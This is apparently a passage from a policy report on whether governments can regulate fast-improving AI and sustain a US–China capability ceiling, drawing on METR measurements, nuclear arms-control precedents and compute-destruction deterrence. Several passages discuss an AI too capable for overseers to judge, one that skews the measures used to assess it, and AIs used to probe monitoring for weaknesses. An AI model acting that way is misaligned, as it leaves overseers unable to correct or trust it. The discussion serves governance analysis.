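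Regulators can't use either measure to predict when AI will become dangerous. Lifland and colleagues pointed out in August that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to track how much AI speeds programmers up. In the simplest version of their forecast, using Kokotajlo's estimates, programmers now work twice as fast as they would without AI, a gain of 1. The gain doubles every five months, and coding is fully automated when it reaches 19, or 20 times the unaided speed. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. New York's RAISE Act will have taken about as long to go from being introduced to taking effect, and the forecasters have shortened their timelines since making that forecast.

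### The speed-up at Anthropic

These trends come mostly from a period when people did the research. METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks suggests that the trends may already be out of date. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate implies that the company made roughly two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in the past year. If that continued, a law that took as long as the AI Act would take as long as eight and a half years of progress at the earlier pace.

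The evidence of acceleration is weaker for the industry as a whole. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR says this may be because its figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

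A doubling of progress implies a much larger change inside the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in steps:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number, so 4 to 9 times.
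3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

The second step uses a very simple economic model, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. But if the estimate is roughly right, a company's researchers could do as much work during a 60-day review as they used to do in 600 days. A regulator wouldn't need to follow all of this work, but it would need to notice the few results that change what a model can do. Those would arrive sooner and among many more results that don't matter.

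In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could slow progress. If the extrapolation is right, almost no new statute could be passed in time, so a government would have to use its existing powers or pass an emergency law.

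### Capability is not the same as effect

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think comparisons like these leave out an important delay between advances in AI and their effects on society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by human and organisational change. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025.

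Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where AI may discover drugs much faster but clinical trials would still take years. They want to know how regulators could make trials faster and more efficient, and they think existing institutions need serious reform.

Slow adoption is a good answer to the objection that regulators can't keep pace, at least for rules about the use of AI. If hospitals take five years to adopt a technology, their regulator has about five years to learn what goes wrong. It is a weaker answer for a ceiling on development because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company that built it has adopted it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

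Kapoor and colleagues also have some evidence against a runaway process inside the laboratories. They asked frontier AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and tasks whose results are not. Newsroom America reports similar results from METR's November update. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations AI models designed to be useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

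These results are consistent with the finding about Anthropic. AI can make researchers several times as fast by writing their code and running their experiments, even if it can't choose a good research direction by itself. A regulator could reasonably expect people to remain a bottleneck for now while planning for the possibility that they won't.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide time, but warn against making it a goal to preserve the status quo. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, than on controlling who has the models. A staged regime would also benefit from resilience, because well-defended hospitals and power companies would suffer less if the regulator were six months late in noticing a model that is good at hacking.

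### What regulators can understand

METR's work suggests that outsiders can judge a developer's claims without knowing as much as the developer. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found, without needing to build a frontier model, that the company's argument did not account for a possible large acceleration before AI research was fully automated. The later investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, about 15 interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. A government could afford a hundred teams of that size if it could find enough people to staff them.

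METR did not control the evidence, since Anthropic could decide what to redact. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws a useful distinction here between opaque reasoning, which is hidden or lacks good tools to interpret it, and incomprehensible reasoning, which a human mind could not understand even with full access.

Rost's example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. It is a simple statistical model, but its maker keeps the details secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges keep using it as long as they received written warnings about its limits. Redactions in a risk report are also a problem of secrecy, which a law giving inspectors full access would mostly fix. Scientists are also making some progress on tools for interpreting AI models, but neither full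 access nor these tools would help much with an AI whose reasoning nobody could follow.

Rost thinks governance theory has always assumed that the governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds. For example, legislators may not see all of a central bank's reasoning, but they can question its governors, check whether inflation met the target and appoint someone else. These checks are independent, so one can be weak while the others still work. Rost argues that they would all fail together if an AI were far more capable than its overseers, because each check depends on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's performance. Even judging the AI by results might not work, since it could influence the measures people use.

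The paper's test case is an AI with authority over people, so its conclusions don't transfer directly to human regulators with authority over AI companies. But Rost says the same pattern can appear wherever the gap between a system and its overseers grows faster than the tools for understanding it. That is an argument for limiting the gap, which a capability ceiling is designed to do. The objection about authority is therefore much stronger against regulating superintelligence after someone has built it than against regulating the steps towards it.

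The concern that regulators can't keep pace does apply to the last gate. In Plan A, officials in the late 2030s would have to judge alignment research done mostly by AIs. If the developer has the burden of proof, officials who can't follow the argument can refuse permission, since they need to understand a system only to approve it. The drawback is that a safe system might never be approved because nobody could explain it to the officials.

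### Whether competition defeats restraint

Vinge's argument about competition applies well to voluntary promises. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because its rivals were not bound by anything similar. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that militaries and governments may cut corners on safety to gain an advantage if nobody stops them.

The claim goes too far if it covers all laws. After the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although each had military reasons to continue. France and China never signed, and continued such tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A treaty that restrained only its members would be much less reassuring for superintelligence, because one outsider might be enough to defeat its purpose.

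Whether outsiders could catch up depends on how many of them can build the technology. Vinge wrote long before anyone knew that frontier AI would need enormous data centres and chips from a few factories. As long as it needs them, a small group of governments can restrain most of the competition. If better algorithms eventually let a small company build the same systems cheaply, Vinge's argument will become much more convincing.

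### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Lawmakers can do the slow work of political negotiation before a crisis by passing requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability levels, as Bengio and colleagues propose. Until those laws are ready, they also want companies to make "if-then" commitments, stating which safety measures each company will take if a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

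Regulation triggered by a capability threshold cannot take effect until testing shows that a model has reached it. METR runs each of its tasks six times, or around 1,000 runs per model, then has people check suspicious successes for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. This is much faster than legislation, but METR skips some models because its staff is limited. A regulator would need enough people to test every model that might reach the threshold.

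Tests can also become too easy to measure the most capable models. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Regulators could not have properly applied a law that took effect at 40 hours until someone wrote longer tasks and found out how long people take to do them. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and had estimated the rest. Legislators who write a trigger therefore also have to fund harder tests before the existing ones become too easy.

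A company close to a threshold has a reason to conclude that it is still below it. Anthropic reported in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace, but Cotra concluded after reading METR's findings that it had already crossed its threshold. Because honest people can disagree about such a number, a legal trigger needs an outside body to measure it.

Triggers work best for dangers that legislators can describe in advance. The AI Act shows how hard that is, since its drafters did not foresee in 2021 which systems would matter most a year and a half later. A law could reduce the problem by including a broad emergency trigger, such as an unexplained jump in scores on several tests at once, that stops further training for 30 days while officials investigate the cause.

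### Regulators that use AI

If AI speeds up researchers, it should also be able to speed up regulators. It can already search huge numbers of records for incidents and sort computing jobs by purpose. A regulator could also use it to check a safety case for inconsistencies or compare a company's claims with its logs. AI would help most with monitoring, where a computer can check many of the results.

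AI would help much less with the parts of regulation that take longest. It can write a bill in a minute, but elected representatives need time to bargain, and people need time to read a rule before they have to obey it. Suppose AI had halved the 32 months of negotiation between the AI Act's proposal and the political agreement. The Act's duties would still have taken about 36 months to arrive, because formal adoption and the notice period took another 20. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would still grow by a factor of nearly 500 in that time.

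METR's result on AI-designed evaluations is also discouraging, because designing evaluations is a large part of an AI regulator's job. AI could quickly get better at this, as it has at many other tasks it once did poorly.

A company's researchers may have an unreleased model while officials use the public one. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, a six-month gap means that the company's AI can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. The regulator could require companies to give evaluators the newest model on the day their own researchers get it. If the rules also made companies wait before using a new model for research, evaluators would have better AI than the researchers during that period. But officials should not rely on a model to assess its own safety, or on a closely related model that might share its flaws.

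### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market in regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private companies to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of these private regulators. The government would supervise the regulators and could revoke the licence of any that failed.

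Private regulators could reduce two kinds of lag. They can match AI companies' salaries, so they should find it easier to hire experts, and they can replace an outdated test without the public consultation that a government agency needs. Competition would also reward them for finding cheaper and less intrusive ways to inspect. Legislators would have to revisit only the outcomes they require, which should change much less often than the methods.

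Developers would choose their own regulator, and many would prefer a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on government supervision to keep regulators from competing for developers by being lenient, so the government still needs enough expertise to recognise a bad regulator.

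The government would have to test regulators directly, for example by giving them models with planted faults, because it could not judge them by waiting for disasters. Suppose it wants the yearly chance of a catastrophe under each regulator's supervision to be below one in 1,000. To be 95% confident of that, it would need about 3,000 years of supervision without a catastrophe, or 600 years with five regulators. A small expert agency could test regulators more easily than it could inspect every developer itself, so relying on regulators reduces the number of experts the government needs, though not how good they must be.

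Private regulators would be best suited to audits and routine testing. They are a poor fit for deciding whether to open a gate, because a single lenient regulator could let through a system that affects everyone, including people in countries that never licensed it.

### Slowing the technology itself

Governments can also give institutions more time by slowing AI development. If officials want the length of tasks AI can complete to double no more than once while they change a rule, the doubling time has to be at least as long as the procedure. If task length doubles every four months, a 15-month procedure like the Montreal Protocol's would require AI to improve 3.75 times more slowly, and a law that takes as long as the AI Act would require it to improve about 13 times more slowly. An agency that could change its limits in two months would need no slowdown by this standard, so faster procedures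 reduce how much governments have to ask developers to slow down.

Critics can reply that a slowdown is a circular solution. If governments are too slow and ignorant to regulate AI, they also can't slow it down in time, because a slowdown needs a law, inspectors and some way to deal with rivals.

Whether regulators can keep pace with AI capability depends on what kind of slowdown they try first. A rule that limits how much of its computing power a company may use for research requires auditors who can count chip-hours at a few companies, but nobody has to decide whether a model is aligned. Judging a safety case for a system near human level takes far more skill. Governments could therefore build the capacity to audit computing use within months, then use the time gained by enforcing the limit to develop the capacity to judge safety cases, which may take years.

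Some circularity remains because someone still has to pass the first rule. California's SB 27 would put its cap in force four months after the bill's introduction, about as fast as China moved in 2023. But if task length doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in the 18 months before independent auditors began work. A federal law might do better, but Congress hasn't passed one.

International restraint is harder to start this way, because the equipment to verify it while data centres keep running isn't ready. Governments could begin with a short halt instead. The speed of the 1963 test ban treaty suggests that they could agree on one if they were frightened enough, but it would be unwise to assume that they will be frightened before AI causes harm.

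A slowdown is wasted if officials don't use it to become faster and better informed. A regulator could publish how long it takes to test a new model, correct a loophole and change a limit, and compare those times with how fast capability is rising. If the regulator still needed a year to correct a loophole after three years of slower progress, that would be a good reason to delay the next stage of development.

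## Keeping the regime in force for decades

Even a regulator that keeps up with AI depends on continued government support. A twenty-year regime has to survive five American presidential elections, several changes in the technology and probably at least one serious crisis between the United States and China.

### How a long regime ends

A country can leave the agreement, and it will usually prepare to do so before announcing it. In August 2022, Russia refused to let American inspectors back into its nuclear bases, six months before it suspended the New START arms treaty. Under an AI agreement, observers could watch for late declarations, postponed inspections, or orders of chips and power stations that a country would need only if the limits no longer applied.

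Unpunished breaches weaken a regime gradually, as the other parties learn how much they can get away with. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, and the two governments argued for five years until the treaty ended in August 2019. A growing delay between an inspector's finding and a penalty is a warning sign. If the delay grows from weeks to most of a year, countries will start to treat the rules as optional.

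A new government may dislike an agreement its predecessor signed. There is usually early warning, because candidates announce their opposition, as Trump did about the Iran nuclear agreement during the 2016 campaign. An agreement is at greater risk if it rests only on a president's signature, which the next president can withdraw in a day.

Companies can win so many exemptions that a regime restricts very little, even if every country stays in it. One company might ask for an exemption for medical research and another for a defence contract, and each request may be reasonable. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and a long ceiling would put far more money at stake. The regulator could publish the share of AI computing that still runs under the full rules. A fall from 95% to 80% in a few years would be a bad sign even if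 every exemption looked harmless.

Finally, better technology can make the rules irrelevant. A government team in a secure laboratory could estimate each year how much computing power it takes to reach the forbidden level. Suppose it takes ten times what people may own without monitoring. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient every year, that margin will last about two years, and if they become 20 times as efficient, about nine months.

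People disagree about whether an AI agreement would get stronger or weaker with age. In Plan A's scenario, international agreements become very stable once lie detection works on people, because anyone planning to cheat then needs an excuse for refusing the test. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, predicts that AI will make enforcement much better over time, but notes that these tools will be weak when the deal has to start. In Gan's model of a pause, by contrast, a growing stock of chips leaves each country less time to respond to cheating, which would weaken an agreement. An agreement that limits chips while enforcement improves would have the best chance of growing stronger.

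### Three nuclear precedents

On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with uranium mines. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the authority's controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

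Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban nuclear weapons, destroy them within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the Americans still had the only bombs, whereas the Americans would have had to destroy those bombs under Gromyko's before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The commission backed the American plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

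The sequence of steps was only part of the problem, since Stalin was already building a bomb and would not give up the Soviet veto. But an AI agreement could easily repeat the dispute over sequence. If China had to reveal all its chips while American companies kept training, it would be in the position the Soviets were in. If American companies had to stop before anyone had counted China's chips, the United States would be asked to accept the sequence Gromyko proposed. Both countries need to give something up at each step, and be able to stop there without being much worse off than when they started.

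The START treaties came close to this. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first on July 31, 1991, and it survived the Soviet Union's collapse five months later, although it took effect only in December 1994. The two sides exchanged data about their weapons and inspected each other's bases to check it. They then reduced their arsenals over seven years, with the same limits for both after three, five and seven years, so neither had to disarm far ahead of the other.

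The START treaties' weakness was that they expired. The first ended in December 2009 before its successor was in force, and inspections stopped for more than a year. New START took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, as Astral Codex Ten notes, and it expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement. An AI ceiling with an expiry date would likewise depend on relations between two governments at the time of renewal.

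The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers was divided into stages. Iran first sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium abroad and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors confirmed this on January 16, 2016, and the United States and the European Union lifted sanctions the same day. Later stages depended mostly on dates set in advance. Some limits on centrifuges were to end after about ten years, and the main limits on enrichment after fifteen.

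Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. His objections included the agreement's expiry dates and its failure to cover missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the 3.67% the agreement allowed.

The first stage of the Iran nuclear deal sensibly put a concession first, then an inspection, then a reward. But Iran needed years to rebuild what it had given up, while an American president could restore sanctions with a signature. An AI deal would have the same flaw if China revealed where its chips were in return for export licences, because the United States could cancel the licences and still know where the chips were. Setting dates for the limits on Iran to expire was a separate mistake, because it let critics say that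 Iran only had to wait. That would have been harder to say if each limit had ended only when Iran met a milestone.

The Iran agreement had a good procedure for handling breaches. If a participant complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could force the sanctions to return by vetoing that resolution, and none could veto the return itself. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

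### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A would punish a serious breach much more severely, through mutually assured compute destruction. The name comes from the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would keep working only while China sent them encrypted "continue" messages. China's data centres would be in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. A country that detected a breach would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres.

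Plan A puts factories and robots in special zones so that the other side can destroy them as well as the data centres. A country that lost only its data centres could quickly replace the chips using its chip factories, and one that kept billions of robots could quickly replace the factories. According to Forethought, retaliation would therefore wipe out most of the physical economy.

Forethought has three doubts about whether the threat would work. The first is that inspectors might notice a breach too late, because an intelligence explosion might take only days with the chips that Plan A would have added by the late 2030s. The cheating country could also set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, but acknowledges that people who strengthen the monitoring also have to study its weaknesses.

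Even if a country detects cheating quickly, it has to act before the cheater can protect its data centres or its results. Forethought proposes keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres. That becomes harder to arrange when a third power catches up. If Europe put some of its data centres within America's reach and the rest within China's, the United States could no longer stop Europe alone. It would have to trust China to help, and China and Europe might cheat together.

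Forethought worries most about whether leaders would carry out the threat to punish a breach. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching a nuclear attack could here stop it from punishing a cheater, because the cheater would destroy that country's data centres in return. The economic damage would be certain and immediate, while the danger from the breach might still be disputed. Leaders would act only if they were still convinced, years after signing, that a fast intelligence explosion was likely to end with AI out of control.

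The threat would probably restrain China more than it would restrain the United States, because retaliation would increase America's relative lead in computing power. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. Each also stores some chips out of the other's reach, and the United States has 80% of these and China 8%. If both sides carried out the threat, China would fall from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth.

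All three parts have to work. Suppose there is a 90% chance of detecting a breach in time, a 90% chance that retaliation succeeds and a 50% chance that leaders order it. A cheater then faces about a 40% chance of punishment. If losing its data centres would be as bad for a country as winning the race would be good, deterring it takes more than a 50% chance of punishment, so leaders would have to be at least 62% likely to give the order.

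Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would be catastrophic. A system that averaged one false alarm every 27 years would have a 31% chance of at least one in a decade. The chance would fall below 1% only if false alarms averaged about one every thousand years. Automatic bombing would also contradict what Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Governments could more safely automate the "continue" messages, since they can switch chips back on after a mistake.

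Either government might also use its power over the other's data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines that China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. China might then gain from destroying both countries' data centres, and American officials who foresaw this would refuse to sign. Chinese officials might similarly fear an unstable American president. The critique suggests that the plan could lead to regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

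One of Plan A's creators still thinks the arrangement would be better than the present situation. Forethought says the team knows about the danger from the extra chips, and that this is why the threat of destruction is so central to its plan. But this does not show that leaders would carry out the threat.

The threat would become less credible between the early 2030s and 2040 as data centres became a larger part of the economy, yet a fast intelligence explosion would make it most necessary near 2040. Smaller penalties would help. If China could stop the messages to one American data centre for a week, its leaders might actually do so in response to a minor breach.

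### Terms that both countries could accept

Plan A expects China to sign partly because it is losing the AI race. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese leaders would share American fears about the speed of change and would prefer an enforced tie to defeat. In return for signing, China would get published algorithms, more computing power and time for its companies to catch up.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that these concessions are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Better verification can't solve this, because a country won't sign an agreement it dislikes even if it is sure the other side would comply.

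A simple example shows when a bargain is possible. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 points and losing it is worth nothing. American leaders think they have an 80% chance of winning, and Chinese leaders put their own chance at 40%. Both can't be right, but rivals are often overconfident. If both think a race carries a 5% risk of a catastrophe in which nobody wins, the United States will want at least 76 points from a deal and China at least 38. That comes to 114, and a deal has only 100 to share. If both put the risk at 30%, they will want at least 56 and 28, which leaves 16 points to bargain over. In this example, a deal becomes possible when both think the risk is above about 17%.

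Friedman criticises Plan A for assuming that the Chinese Communist Party will change its position once it understands the stakes. The example partly supports Plan A's assumption, because more fear makes a bargain easier. But leaders can fully understand the danger and still refuse terms that would leave them permanently behind.

China may also doubt that it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in areas including batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. A confident country may not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. The Plan A author replied that the country falling behind will generally want a deal more, so the United States would become keener if China caught up. This is reasonable, but both countries have to want a deal at the same time,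 so the best moment is probably when each thinks it could lose.

American opponents also have a serious argument, which is that Plan A could help China win the AI race if it collapsed. Forethought warns that China would then be in a much stronger position than it is today if nobody destroyed the data centres. Even if both sides destroyed them, China would keep the algorithms and probably the best chip technology. Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. It still supports the plan's basic logic, because it expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

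The United States could try to make China more willing to accept a deal by making the alternative worse. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Chip controls are the obvious tool, at least until China can make enough chips of its own. But the threat works only if the United States would lift the restrictions in return for a deal, and the Iran agreement gives China a reason to doubt that it would.

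An equal ceiling might be easier to agree on than shared algorithms. If neither country could go above a certain level, the one behind would catch up through its own work. At its present speed, a country eight months behind would reach the ceiling about eight months after the leader did. China would not stay in second place permanently, and the United States would not have to hand over any research, though the two countries could still share safety findings. The United States would lose its lead in the best models but could keep its advantage in chips. An equal ceiling would give China less than Plan A does, so Chinese negotiators might also want some of the chip controls lifted.

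### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026 the two governments had set up talks on AI and made one promise about its military use. Neither had accepted a limit on how capable AI may become.

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents and on a special AI dialogue in November. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on regular contact between officials suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Regular contact matters for a long regime because officials can keep talking when the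 two presidents fall out.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi also agreed at the November summit in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not discuss how to define it. A capability ceiling would need a definition of superintelligence.

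The promise requires little of either country, because neither has to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. But it fits the early stage of MIRI's draft treaty, in which governments build confidence before they take harder steps.

Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. In August, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a leaked letter in which the State Department warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Forcing that choice would make it harder to bring everyone into one regime.

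American sceptics also doubt China's intentions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia, accepts that Beijing has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety but sees little willingness there to make and keep strong commitments. Some people in Beijing distrust the nuclear precedents. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor mentions the nuclear cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis, and a Chinese counterpart answers, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

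American policy is still unsettled. *Recursive Self-Denial* (Rhodium Group, December 2) says the United States could bargain with China over technology controls or enforce them strictly, but that a middle path is more likely. That could be the worst preparation for a deal, since half-enforced controls annoy China without giving the United States much to trade. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) had urged both governments to define their urgent safety concerns and share some AI research. A joint list of concerns or a test of the incident channel at the leaders' next meeting, planned for mid-December in Miami, would be better evidence of political will than another general promise.

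### Planned exits and safe fallbacks

A country is more likely to sign an agreement that it can leave, but an easy exit makes leaving more tempting. A long notice period is a common compromise. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave after three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it declared that only that one day remained. An AI treaty could require a year's notice, and restart the full year if a country withdrew its notice and later decided to leave after all. Inspections would continue throughout the year, so that no country could use it to prepare to start restricted development as soon as it left.

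If the agreement fails without notice, governments need a fallback that requires very little trust. The best option is probably a temporary shutdown of the largest training sites, because governments can confirm by satellite that a big data centre is using no power. A 90-day shutdown would be expensive, but unlike bombing it is reversible, so frightened leaders would be more likely to order it. It would also give them time to find out whether the suspected breach was real.

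National laws can keep a ceiling on AI training in force after a treaty ends. When New START expired, the legal limits on the United States and Russia ended the same day. If each party to an AI treaty also wrote the ceiling into its own law, the ceiling would remain until legislators repealed it. A determined government could still ignore its law, but the treaty's failure alone would not make it legal for companies to train above the ceiling.

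Governments also need a plan for ending the regime after it succeeds. Otherwise, unused chips and banned methods would become available all at once. Governments could make the final increase in the ceiling in small steps and review banned methods one at a time. If two countries could switch off each other's chips, they could remove those controls in ten equal batches, with an inspection after each. As under START, neither side would ever be much more exposed than the other.

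Written instructions might look like this:

| What happens | Capability limits | Monitoring | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country gives notice that it will leave | The ceiling stays for a full year | Continues until the last day | No new chips for the country that is leaving |
| Inspectors report a serious breach | The ceiling drops to the previous stage after 30 days unless both countries vote to keep it | Extra inspections at the suspected sites | Deliveries to the accused country stop |
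| Nobody can tell whether the other side is complying | All large training runs stop for 90 days | Satellites and inspectors confirm that the sites are off | Factories hold their deliveries |
| Developers meet the final milestones | The ceiling rises in small steps and then ends | Continues for several more years | Restrictions end in equal batches |

The regime would borrow from the Iran nuclear agreement by not letting any country veto the penalty for a breach. A country that was falling behind in AI might make false accusations to get the ceiling on AI development lowered for everyone. Requiring inspectors, rather than a rival government, to report breaches would reduce this risk.

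The two countries should practise the shutdown before they need it. Every year, each could switch off one large site for a day while the other used satellites and inspectors to confirm that it was off. The drills would reveal technical faults. If one government started making excuses not to take part, the other would also learn early that the agreement was in trouble.
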